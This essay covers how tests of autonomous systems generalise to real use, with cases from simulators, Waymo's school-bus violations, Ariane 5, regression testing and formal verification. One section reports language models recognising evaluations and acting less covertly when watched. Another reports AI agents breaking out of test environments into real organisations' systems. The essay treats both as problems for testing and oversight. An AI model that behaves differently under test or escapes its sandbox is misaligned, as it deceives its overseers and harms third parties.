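Even a correct test verdict applies only to a run in the test setting. If the delivery robot passes 3,000 crossing tests in a simulator, someone still has to infer how it will behave on a street.

Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of situation x in real use and in the tests, and let f(x) be the probability that the system fails in that situation in real use. Its failure rate in real use is the sum of p(x) × f(x) over all situations. Testers measure the sum of q(x) × g(x), where g(x) is the probability that the system fails in the test version of situation x. They can use importance sampling to correct for the difference between q and p, but they still have to assume that g equals f.

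### What simulators leave out

Testers can use public roads, closed courses or simulators. Li and colleagues note that testers have the least control on public roads and the most in simulators, where they can set the map and the weather.

That control usually makes a test less realistic. A simulated camera may have no dirt on its lens, which may lead to a false acceptance, where the robot passes the test but would fail on a street. A simulated car that replays a recorded drive will not brake when the robot edges forward, as a human driver might, which may lead to a false rejection, where the robot fails the test but would succeed on a street. Li and colleagues also warn that simulated vehicles sometimes accelerate unrealistically fast or slowly, which can mislead testers about how a driving system handles critical situations.

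Engineers sometimes leave out part of the system under test. *Using X-Plane 10 with ArduPilot SITL*, a guide to connecting a flight simulator to the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, describes one such case. The simulator delivers sensor data about 27 times a second, whereas ArduPilot's simulations normally use 1,200. Filling in the missing readings introduces small errors that can disrupt the software that estimates the aircraft's state from its sensors. The developers therefore bypass this estimator and give the autopilot the true state, so a test flown this way can't reveal a bad setting in the estimator. The simulated aircraft may also fly differently depending on how busy the computer is.

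### Which faults a simulator can reveal

Simulators are still good at exposing many ordinary programming mistakes. In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, Timperley, Afzal and colleagues examined 228 bugs that ArduPilot's developers had fixed by October 2017. They found that most were not hard to reproduce in simulation, though they had expected the opposite.

| What it takes to trigger or observe the bug | Bugs out of 228 |
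|---|---|
| Physical hardware | 10 |
| Several events at the same time | 13 |
| Particular surroundings, such as wind | 22 |
| A particular configuration of the software | 81 |

The first three conditions are difficult to simulate, but at least 183 of the bugs (80%) need none of them. One of these bugs was a missing line of code that made a command to release the parachute also start a motor test. The researchers could expose it in simulation with two commands. A simulator can also reproduce the 81 bugs that depend on configuration, if testers try the right settings.

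The 80% figure covers only bugs that people had already found. Timperley and colleagues often couldn't tell whether someone had discovered a bug in flight or in simulation, and they acknowledge that simple bugs may be easier to report and fix. They classified the bugs mostly by reading the fixes and ran the faulty version only in some cases. ArduPilot's control loop is relatively simple, so the share may be lower for a robot with a more complicated design.

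Testers may not find a fault before a system is deployed, even if their simulator can reproduce it. After the ExoMars lander crashed, investigators knew which circumstances to simulate, and when they did, the simulated lander crashed too.

### The same tests in a simulator and on a track

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared simulated and physical driving, using a car one sixteenth of normal size, an 11-metre track and a simulated copy of both. Three designs of neural network steered the car from camera images. The researchers trained each design once on simulated images and once on real ones, then checked that every network could drive 50 laps in the setting it was trained for without leaving the track.

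They then distorted the camera images during driving, for example with blur, fog or extra brightness. They tested each of the three designs with 19 kinds of distortion at five strengths, which made 285 one-lap tests in each setting.

| Result of the lap | Simulator | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 88 | 79 |
| Left the track but recovered | 45 | 15 |
| Left the track and did not recover | 152 | 191 |

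The real car and the simulator had similar numbers of successful laps, but individual results often differed. The outcome was equally severe in 165 of the 285 pairs (58%), worse on the real car in 76, and worse in the simulator in 44.

A pass in the simulator was informative, but it could not replace a test on the track. When the researchers followed up 86 tests that the car had passed in the simulator, the real car failed 25 of them (29%). In 21 of those 25, it left the track and did not recover. Across all the distorted-image tests, including a further set described below, the real car failed about 71% of the time.

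In a further set of tests, Stocco and colleagues added patterns designed to mislead the network. The simulator overestimated the effect of these patterns, and none of the 36 tests had a worse outcome on the real car than in simulation. One design completed all 12 of its laps on the track but only 4 of 12 in the simulator. The researchers think that noise in real images makes such patterns less effective.

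How accurate a simulator seems also depends on what testers compare. Before the researchers distorted any images, the distributions of steering commands for the simulated and real cars were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars followed different paths. Friction, battery voltage, sudden changes in light and the delay between a command and the movement of the wheels affect only the real car.

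These figures probably reflect more than the effect of the setting. The networks in the two settings had the same design but different training, and their output varied randomly from run to run. The researchers drove one lap per test in each setting and did not report how often two laps in the same setting would give different results. The small car also met no traffic and drove no faster than 5 km/h, so the 29% should not be applied to cars on public roads.

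Simulation can help testers choose which physical tests to run. Stocco and colleagues measured how uncertain each network was during its simulated laps. If they had repeated on the track only the more uncertain half of the 86 passes, they would have found 21 of the 25 failures. The four missed failures were all severe. The researchers describe the loss as 5%, which is four out of all 86 tests, but the share of severe failures missed, four of 21 or 19%, is more relevant to someone worried about accidents.

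Running more simulations can't make up for having too few physical tests. Suppose testers randomly pick 59 of the tests the delivery robot passed in simulation and repeat them on a street, and the robot passes them all. They can then claim with 95% confidence that the robot would fail on the street in fewer than 5% of the tests it passed in simulation. Another million simulated passes would not lower that 5% limit.

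A second simulator offers only a partial check. Stocco and colleagues cite work by Borg and colleagues that found low agreement between test results in two simulators. If the results differ, at least one simulator must be wrong about the real world, but both may be wrong even if the results match, because they may leave out the same thing. Testers also have to decide whether to count a failure that appears in only one simulator. If they do, they will miss fewer real faults but investigate more false alarms.

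Some newer simulators learn from recordings instead of relying on people to build every scene. Stocco and colleagues mention SurfelGAN, which Waymo developed to generate realistic sensor data. These simulators may produce more lifelike images, but the events they simulate may still be unrealistic. If few drivers in the recordings brake for a robot on the kerb, the model has little data from which to learn that reaction. Testers would need to compare its predictions with real outcomes, especially in the rare situations where they most want to use a simulator.

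### Waymo and the school buses

Testing on real roads avoids the simulator's omissions, but a fleet can drive a very long way without showing how it behaves in a particular situation. Waymo's encounters with school buses are a well-documented example. Drivers in Texas, as in other US states, must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and remain stopped.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a school bus, then drove around its front and along its side while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. Given that mileage and their discussions with Waymo, investigators thought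 it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of a priority vehicle, and the car drove on. The fault appeared only when the existing feature was combined with the new prediction method.

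The recall filing doesn't describe the tests Waymo ran on the August release, so it is unclear whether they included stopped school buses. If they did, the tests did not prevent the fault from reaching public roads. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo for all its tests and simulations of this behaviour (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate how often the cars failed per encounter.

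The fault was rare per mile. Waymo reported 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November. At the rate NHTSA gave, its cars would have driven about 14 million miles in that time, or 1.2 million miles per citation. A test fleet with the same citation rate would have to drive about 3.6 million miles for a 95% chance of receiving at least one. There were certainly more violations than citations, so the fault would have shown up sooner, but a few dozen staged encounters with school buses might have been a much more efficient test. The time of year may also have mattered, because most American schools are closed in July and road tests in the weeks before the August release would have met few school buses. The filings don't mention this as a factor.

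Waymo reported no collisions from this behaviour, so it would not have appeared in the company's crash statistics. Waymo found what it calls the first known event, also on 22 September, through its own monitoring. In Austin, Texas, bus drivers had not reported anything to the school district's police. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district reviewed its buses' stop-arm camera video only after the Atlanta incident and found 20 violations since classes began in August. If any happened in August, the change that reached most cars in mid-September is unlikely to explain those. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes a letter in which the district described a car passing a bus while a student was still in the road.

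Between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation" in its filing, Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles, but its cars continued to pass school buses illegally. In early December, the Austin school district provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. A district official told School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*) that two or three more violations followed. Waymo told The Independent that its work with the district included joint data collection on light patterns. Such data could improve how the cars recognise buses, but probably not within days. By late January, the district had counted 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026).

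One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus on a five-lane Austin street on 12 January. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

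The November validation may therefore have been sound for the fault Waymo had diagnosed. But the system in use also includes the remote assistant, the question on their screen and the video they see. Tests of the driving software alone, or of cars and buses in a parking lot, could easily leave out a wrong answer from an assistant more than a thousand miles away.

Later in 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had been adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how many stopped buses the cars have met since then and how many of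 those buses had cameras. The period also includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

### When the system recognises the test

Language models may behave differently when they are being tested, whereas Waymo cars, as far as anyone has reported, do not. A language-model agent receives its surroundings largely as text, and an invented company or an unusually convenient password can suggest that the situation is a test.

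In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the share of test runs in which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness made models less likely to act covertly, so it can change the behaviour that testers are trying to measure.

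Suppose an agent takes an unauthorised action in 1% of runs when it treats the task as real, and never when it treats the task as a test. If it treats every task in real use as real, its failure rate there is 1%. Its failure rate in testing depends on the share of tests it treats as tests.

| Share of test runs recognised | Failure rate in the tests |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98% |
| 20.6% | 0.79% |
| 90% | 0.10% |
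| 100% | 0% |

At 20.6%, the error is small compared with the statistical uncertainty in most tests of this kind. At 90%, testers would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of ten, and more runs would only make them more confident in the wrong figure, because the tests would mostly sample how the agent behaves when on guard rather than in use.

Test awareness could affect results more than the measured share suggests. Researchers typically detect it from a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. It may also recognise some tests more often than others. A scenario that gives an agent a reason to delete evidence is likely to look more artificial than a request to sort a spreadsheet, and the agent's behaviour matters more in the first case. Awareness can also make an agent behave worse in a test than in real use, because it may take risks that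 it would avoid with a real customer's files.

Testers can look for the effect by running the same task with and without the suspected clues. If the agent behaves worse when the clues are gone, the original result was too favourable. If its behaviour doesn't change, the testers have learned only that those particular clues don't matter.

Testers can also build tests from real usage, for example by giving a new model requests that people sent to an earlier one. For a single answer to a single question, this can come very close to real use. Imitating real use is harder for an agent that takes dozens of steps, because testers have to imitate the mailboxes, websites and files it would use. Mistakes in the imitation may reveal to the agent that it is being tested, and they cause the same problems as mistakes in a simulator. Old requests also won't include the new kinds of work that people give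 an agent because it is more capable than the last one.

Monitoring after release avoids this gap because it observes the system in real use. Some failures will still do harm before anyone corrects them, but developers can limit the harm by first releasing the system to a few closely supervised users. They also need an oracle that works on real tasks, where nobody has prepared the right answer. Finally, monitoring depends on having the right records. Austin's school district had its evidence because its buses had cameras, but nobody noticed the pattern until someone had a reason to look.

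### When the setting is not what the testers believe

In July 2026, it emerged that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The testers had believed the agents were isolated from those systems.

Besides causing harm, a mistake like this changes what the results mean. An agent that can reach the outside world may find help or answers there, so its score no longer measures what it can do in a closed network. The break-ins did show that such agents can successfully attack a real target. They are weaker evidence of whether an agent would do so knowingly, since it may have mistaken the target for part of the exercise.

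Testers can check the isolation before they start by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. If the attempt succeeds, the environment isn't isolated. If it fails, they know that one route is closed, but the agent may find another they didn't try. Tests of the enclosure can't prove that there is no way out, just as tests of the agent can't prove that it will never fail. It is safer to block every connection except those on a short list, and to have a separate system record the traffic and stop the run if anything else gets through.

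## What happens to the tests when the system changes?

Developers usually change a system after testing it. They correct faults, replace sensors and retrain networks, and a supplier may update the language model behind a company's software agent without notice. A change can reduce the value of earlier testing in three ways.

Some test cases become outdated. If the developers raise the delivery robot's eight-second rule to ten seconds, a test that requires the robot to cross in front of a car nine seconds away will fail a robot that correctly waits. Outdated tests like this cost money but seldom mislead anyone for long, because the failure leads someone to check the test.

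Other test cases keep passing but no longer test what their author intended. Suppose a test times a simulated car to be 40 metres, or four seconds, from the crossing at 20 seconds into the run, because the old robot reached the kerb then. A faster robot reaches the kerb at 15 seconds, when the car is still 90 metres, or nine seconds, away, and starts crossing at once. It obeys the rule and passes, but the test no longer checks whether it waits for a close car. Testers can prevent this by having the robot's arrival at the kerb trigger the car, and by reporting an error instead of a pass if the car was not close enough.

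Evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one, even if every test case still works. This problem also arises when the software stays the same but its use changes, as happened with the Ariane 5 rocket.

### Old software on a new rocket

On 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the launch sequence of its first flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to software reused from Ariane 4.

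The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One function aligned the system before launch. It had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, as it had on Ariane 4. The function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 4 had never exceeded that limit while the function was running. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster, so the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way.

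The programmers had protected some similar conversions against this error but not this one, because they reasoned that the value would stay well within its limit, which was true for Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that nobody had tested the function on a simulation of the new rocket's trajectory. When investigators later ran the software with data from the actual flight, it failed again.

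Ariane 4's successful flights were good evidence of how the software handled Ariane 4's trajectories, but they didn't test it at larger horizontal velocities. More such flights would not have exposed the fault, but one simulated launch with the new trajectory could have. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* therefore recommends complete tests with realistic input data and as much real equipment as possible. It also recommends that no software function run during flight unless it is needed.

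### Which tests to run again

The simplest form of regression testing is to rerun every test after every change, but this quickly takes a lot of computing. In *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (2017), Memon, Gao and colleagues reported that Google ran about 150 million tests on an average day and still could not test each change separately. Of the 5.5 million tests affected by changes during the study period, only about 63,000 ever failed.

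Testers can save effort by repeating only the tests that a change could affect. In *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997), Rothermel and Harrold compare the old and new versions of a program to find where their possible execution paths differ. They also record which parts of the old program each test ran. If a programmer changes how the delivery robot responds to losing its satellite signal, and only 12 of 1,000 tests reached that code, testers need to repeat only those 12.

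Researchers call a selection method safe if it never leaves out an existing test that would reveal a fault in the new version. Rothermel and Harrold's method is safe when the old program passed the tests, their expected results are still correct, and everything except the changed code stays the same, so that a test that doesn't reach the change runs exactly as before. A new version of a software library breaks the last condition unless the testers treat the library as part of the program. A nondeterministic robot also breaks it, as does a change that slows the processor down and delays an unrelated component. Even a safe selection can't reveal faults that all the existing tests miss, and if none of them covers a new feature, someone has to write a test that does.

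Testers can also rank the tests and run the ones most likely to fail first. Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Test Selection*, trained a model on past results at Facebook to predict which tests a change would break. Using it to select tests halved the computing cost of testing while still reporting over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and only one of those failures has to be reported for the change to be caught. This seems a good trade-off for everyday changes. Before releasing a new version of the robot's crossing logic, however, its developers should still run every test, because a model trained on past changes may miss failures caused by an unusual one.

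### Tests that fail without a change

A regression test is useful because a new failure points to the latest change. Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same version, weaken that inference. In *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (2016), John Micco reported that about 1.5% of Google's test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. He also reported that 84% of transitions from passing to failing involved a flaky test.

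Bhardwaj cites research in which only 2–16% of test failures in large projects were flaky. Both findings can be true, because a real fault can make a test fail on every run until someone fixes it. Such a fault adds many failures to the total but only one change from passing to failing.

Even a low rate of chance failures causes trouble in a large test suite. If each of 1,000 tests independently fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail after a harmless change and need investigating. In *Cost of Flaky Tests in Continuous Integration*, Leinen, Elsner and colleagues (2024) estimated that flaky tests took up at least 2.5% of developers' productive time on a commercial project.

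Many teams rerun a failed test and accept the change if it passes on a later attempt. This is reasonable when the cause is in the test, such as a slow network connection, but dangerous when it is in the system. If a new version of the robot sets off too early in 20% of runs, and the team allows three attempts at the crossing test, they will accept the version 99.2% of the time. Testers of a nondeterministic system therefore have to count the failures instead of rerunning the test until it passes.

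### Why retraining defeats test selection

Selecting tests works when a change is confined to code that only some tests run. A neural network has no separate parts that only some tests run. Retraining the pedestrian detector can alter most of the numbers inside it, and the detector uses those numbers to process every image. A selection program would therefore choose every test that uses the detector. It could still leave out the unit tests of the arrival-time function, but this would save little time because those tests run quickly.

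The same is true of a software agent when its developers rewrite its instructions, since the language model reads them on every run. An agent can also change without the company making any change of its own that would trigger a test. In Bhardwaj's hypothetical example, an agent sends customers' requests to the right department 93% of the time on Monday but only 71% by Wednesday, because the supplier has replaced the model.

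A new version of a system can perform better on average and still fail cases that the old version handled correctly. Suppose the old detector classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and the new one 930. The new detector gets 70 images wrong, and the averages don't show whether the old one got those right. If the two detectors made their mistakes independently, the new one would correctly classify 93 images that the old one got wrong, and misclassify 63 that the old one got right. Researchers call these 63 new errors negative flips, and they would matter a great deal if many of the images showed children.

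In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan, Xiong and colleagues reduced negative flips in image classifiers by training the new model to imitate the old one, especially on images the old one had classified correctly. Negative flips also occur in language models. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues report that their training method cut them by up to 40% when they updated task-specific models from Llama 1 to Llama 2, so at least 60% remained. Developers still have to rerun the tests that the old model passed and compare the results case by case as well as on average.

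### How many runs it takes to compare two versions

When an agent is nondeterministic, a single failure by the new version on a task that the old version completed may be a regression or chance. Testers have to compare the two versions' success rates, which takes more runs than most people expect.

Suppose the old version succeeds 95% of the time and the new one 90%. The testers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If the two success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of runs each version needs is approximately

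n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The term in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 430.

| Old success rate | New success rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | about 46 |
| 95% | 85% | about 140 |
| 95% | 90% | about 430 |
| 95% | 94% | about 8,150 |

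Large drops take relatively few runs to detect. The hypothetical fall from 93% to 71% would take about 44 runs per version. Small drops take many more runs, so they cost more to detect. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so the 860 runs in the third row would cost $4,300 to $12,900.

That is the number of runs needed for one comparison. A company that wants to know whether its agent has become worse at any of 20 kinds of task needs about 430 runs of each version for each kind. Even if nothing had changed, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among the 20 comparisons lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the requirement to about 820 runs of each version for each kind of task. Testers can measure several things in the same runs, such as success and unauthorised actions, but each comparison has its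 own risk of a false alarm.

### AgentAssay's attempt to reduce the cost

AgentAssay, the testing framework that uses Chao1 to estimate path coverage, combines several ways of making such comparisons cheaper. It also allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to decide between pass and fail. If the required success rate is 85% and an agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the 95% interval is about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the lower end of the interval is just above 85% and the agent passes.

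The framework's best-established way to reduce the number of test runs is a sequential test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester checks the evidence after every run and stops once there is enough. In the example with 95% and 90%, the odds in favour of a regression start at 1. Each failure doubles them, because a failure is twice as likely if the true success rate is 90%. Each success multiplies them by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. The tester reports a regression when the odds reach 16 and accepts the new version when they fall to 0.21. Four failures in a row from the start would be enough to reject the new version, and 29 successes in a row would be enough to accept it.

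The table shows how much each simplification saves for this example, with the same error rates.

| Comparison | Runs of the new version |
|---|---|
| Neither rate known, change in either direction | about 430 |
| Neither rate known, only a drop matters | about 340 |
| Old rate already known to be 95%, only a drop matters | about 150 |
| The same, with a sequential test | about 80 to 90 on average |

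The first two comparisons also require running the old version as many times as the new one. Much of the saving therefore comes from already knowing the old version's rate, which requires good records of that version under the same conditions.

Bhardwaj also proposes a way to learn more from each run. His program turns every trace into a list of 14 numbers, which he calls a behavioural fingerprint. The numbers describe things such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its output was and whether it recovered from errors. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions. This can reveal changes that success rates would miss, such as an agent taking twice as many steps to reach the same answer. But a different fingerprint does not necessarily mean that the agent has got worse. Its fingerprint would also change if it learned to write shorter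 replies, and someone would have to judge whether that change was for the worse.

In his main comparison, which covered four language models and three kinds of work, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, or 78% fewer. It stopped at 22 almost every time because no agent ever failed. The experiment therefore shows how quickly the method accepts an agent that always succeeds, but not how often it would catch one that had become worse. The runs were also short and cost less than half a cent on average, far below the $5 to $15 that makes the problem pressing.

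Fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time according to one of the paper's tables and about 80% according to its text. Tests of the success rate detected none, because the success rate had not changed. The results include no false-alarm rate for the fingerprints.

The largest saving Bhardwaj claims is 100%, which he gets by analysing stored traces instead of running the agent. Stored traces can show whether the old version broke a rule but, as he acknowledges elsewhere in the paper, not how a new version will behave. Another of his techniques starts the sequential test from the previous version's results. Its error rates hold only if the two versions' success rates differ by no more than half the drop the test is designed to detect, which is close to assuming that the drop hasn't happened.

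AgentAssay's code is public, but the paper is a single-author technical report, and no independent check of its results appears to have been published. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately worsened agents are in preparation, and these would test the method much better. The sequential test is based on older mathematics and doesn't depend on those experiments.

### After a failure and a repair

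Regression tests can show whether a repair has broken something they cover, but not how much new evidence the repaired system needs before anyone can again claim a low failure rate. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) addresses this question for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor.

The requirement was a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 demands, with 99% confidence. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, meeting this requirement takes 4,602 demands without a failure. If the software fails during the test, the engineers have to correct the fault. A regulator might then treat the corrected program as new and require the same test again. This sounds strict because it gives no credit for the successful demands before the failure.

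Littlewood and Wright show that repeating the same test after a repair can be too lenient, because it ignores the failure. If a program fails on its first demand, the regulator has a reason to doubt its quality. A bad program will also pass eventually if the test is repeated enough times. If the repairs achieve nothing and the true failure rate stays at 1 in 1,000, each attempt has about a 1% chance of success, so the program has about a 50% chance of passing within 69 attempts.

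They therefore count all the demands since testing began, including the failed one. With one failure, the total has to reach 6,635. They also consider a different requirement, a 99% probability that the software will handle its next 46 demands without a failure. This also takes 4,602 demands if none fail, but a total of 9,229 if one does.

| First failure | Further demands to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Further demands to predict 46 successes |
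|---|---|---|
| On demand 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| On demand 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| On demand 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| On demand 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

All these further demands must be failure-free. Under the first requirement, a late failure makes the next test shorter than the first test because most of the earlier successes still count, whereas under the second requirement the next test is always longer. This is because the first requirement ignores how unreliable the software might be in the remaining 1% of cases, while a prediction has to include that possibility. With this prior, the average estimate of the failure rate after r failures in n demands is (r + 1)/(n + 2), so one failure roughly doubles the number of demands needed to bring that estimate back down.

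Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction for safety-critical systems because users care about whether the system will work, not about a bound on its failure rate. Their argument is persuasive, but both calculations assume that the repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. That assumption is cautious if the repair worked, but far too optimistic if it introduced a worse fault. They acknowledge this problem but don't solve it. The assumption is easier to defend for a corrected line in the crossing logic than for a pedestrian detector repaired by retraining, since retraining can change how the detector responds to any image.

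### Counting past use as evidence

Developers often want to reuse a component and count its record in earlier products as evidence of its reliability. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has a procedure for this, and engineers call such software "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a typical case in which a company has logs of about 100 million hours of an operating system performing a function without failing. The company needs only 46 million failure-free hours to claim, with 99% confidence, a failure rate below one per 10 million hours.

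They argue that the claim usually fails anyway, because few records meet the conditions that the arithmetic depends on. For example, the runs must be independent, every failure must be detected, and the inputs in the new use must follow exactly the same probability distribution as in the old one.

To show why they insist on "exactly", they describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a certain combination of inputs. That combination never occurs in the operating record. If the new system occasionally produces it, the software enters maintenance mode and stops doing its job, even though the old and new inputs are otherwise identical.

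A record from an old use can still support a modest claim about a new use that isn't identical to it. Suppose the record supports a failure rate below 1 in a million runs, and 1 run in 10,000 in the new use involves something absent from the old use. If the rest of the new use matches the old, the worst case is that the software fails in all of those runs, so the company can still claim a failure rate of at most about 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times weaker than the original claim but may be enough for some purposes. On Ariane 5, the new conditions were part of every flight, so the worst case was failure on every flight, and the old record would have supported no claim about the failure rate.

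The company also has to know what is new, which can be difficult. Ladkin and Littlewood mention software whose developers had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals, by their own account, and assured the assessors that it had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Years of operation with good GPS reception could not have revealed the dependence.

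Past use is most convincing as evidence for systems that return to the same starting state after each demand, as many protection systems do. A delivery robot that remembers which streets were blocked doesn't do this, and neither does an agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks. Their past runs are still useful evidence, but applying the 3/p rule to their hours or tasks would overstate its strength.

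### Tests that outlast a version

Testers can limit these losses by writing tests against requirements, because such tests usually last longer than tests written against the code. If the oracle for the eight-second rule takes the positions of the robot and the car from the simulator, it will work with a new sensor, a new route planner or completely rewritten software. A test that checks whether a function returned "wait" will break if a programmer renames the function. Requirement-based tests still need revision when the requirement changes, and they take longer to run because they usually involve more of the system. Unit tests are still worth having for the parts that seldom change.

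With a stable library of scenarios, developers can run the same tests on every version and see which cases it newly passes or fails. The scenarios remain usable with a new version as long as they still create the intended situation. The library becomes less informative if developers repeatedly adjust the system until it passes, since later versions may do better on the library than on the street. Hiding some scenarios from the developers reduces this problem. Testers also need to add scenarios when the robot moves to a new city, and to search again for weaknesses after each change, because the situations in which the old version came closest to failing may be easy for the new one.

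Recordings of real situations are relatively easy to reuse. Engineers can feed the same camera images to the old and new pedestrian detectors and compare what each one finds, as long as the camera hasn't been replaced. Recordings are less useful for testing decisions, because recorded drivers can't react to the robot. Once the new robot's actions would have changed what happened next, the recording is no longer valid, and testers need a simulator or a street test.

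The same limit applies to a software agent. Testers can replay the recorded results of its searches and database queries as long as the new version makes the same requests. If it makes a different request, or sends an email that the old version never sent, they have no recorded response to replay.

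## What do formal proof and runtime monitoring add, and how is the evidence combined?

Replays, simulations and street tests let testers judge more executions, but never all of them. Formal verification can cover every execution, at least in a model of the system.

### Checking every reachable state

Suppose the delivery robot carries its parcels behind a door and must never move with the door open. A small model of the robot keeps track of the door (open or closed), the wheels (moving or stopped) and whether the software has given the wheels clearance to start. That makes eight conceivable states. Five rules determine how the state can change:

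1. If the wheels are stopped, the door can open.
2. If the door is open, it can close.
3. If the door is closed and the wheels are stopped, the software can give clearance.
4. If there is clearance, the wheels can start, which uses up the clearance.
5. If the wheels are moving, they can stop.

A model checker starts from the robot's initial state (door closed, wheels stopped, no clearance), applies every rule that fits, and repeats this for each new state it reaches. In this model it soon finds a violation, in which the software gives clearance, a customer opens the door, and then the wheels start. The checker returns these three steps as a counterexample.

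Testers could easily miss this fault. If clearance comes a twentieth of a second before the wheels start, a tester who opens the door at a random moment during a 30-second stop has a 1 in 600 chance of hitting that interval. The tester would need about 1,800 such stops for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

The programmer changes the first rule so that opening the door also cancels any clearance. The model checker now finds only four reachable states.

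| State | Door | Wheels | Clearance | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closed | Stopped | No | B, C |
| B | Open | Stopped | No | A |
| C | Closed | Stopped | Yes | B, D |
| D | Closed | Moving | No | A |

Every step from one of these four states leads to another of the four, so the search is complete. The wheels never move while the door is open in any reachable state, so the requirement holds in every execution of the model, however long. The model allows about 2 × 10^18 different sequences of 100 steps. Running them all at a billion a second would take over 65 years and would not test anything beyond step 100.

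This also helps with the enormous numbers of paths that Winikoff and Cranefield counted in BDI agents, because many paths lead to the same state and a model checker has to examine each state only once. But the number of states can also become too large. Each additional yes-or-no variable can double it, so a model with 100 of them may have about 10^30 states. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) names this "state space explosion" and the work of writing the specification as the main drawbacks of model checking. Engineers reduce the number of states by leaving out detail, which also makes the model differ from the robot.

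Theorem proving derives the requirement from a description of the system by logical steps rather than by listing states, so it can handle infinitely many states, such as every possible speed and position. Luckcuck describes a proof by Mitsch and colleagues that a ground rover will not collide with fixed or moving obstacles, in which the software carried out 85% of the steps automatically. Hardware engineers use related methods on arithmetic circuits. In 2023, engineers reported proving that a circuit divides 64-bit numbers correctly in 7.5 hours of computing, whereas trying every pair of inputs would take about 10^22 years. According to Luckcuck, theorem proving is harder to learn than model checking, and its results are harder to explain to people without the mathematical background.

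### The case for proof

*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) argues that the most important thing to verify about an autonomous system is how it makes decisions. It recommends putting the high-level decisions in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, separate from the software that controls movement. The agent usually needs to know only whether an obstacle is too close, not its exact distance. That question has two possible answers, which keeps the number of cases manageable.

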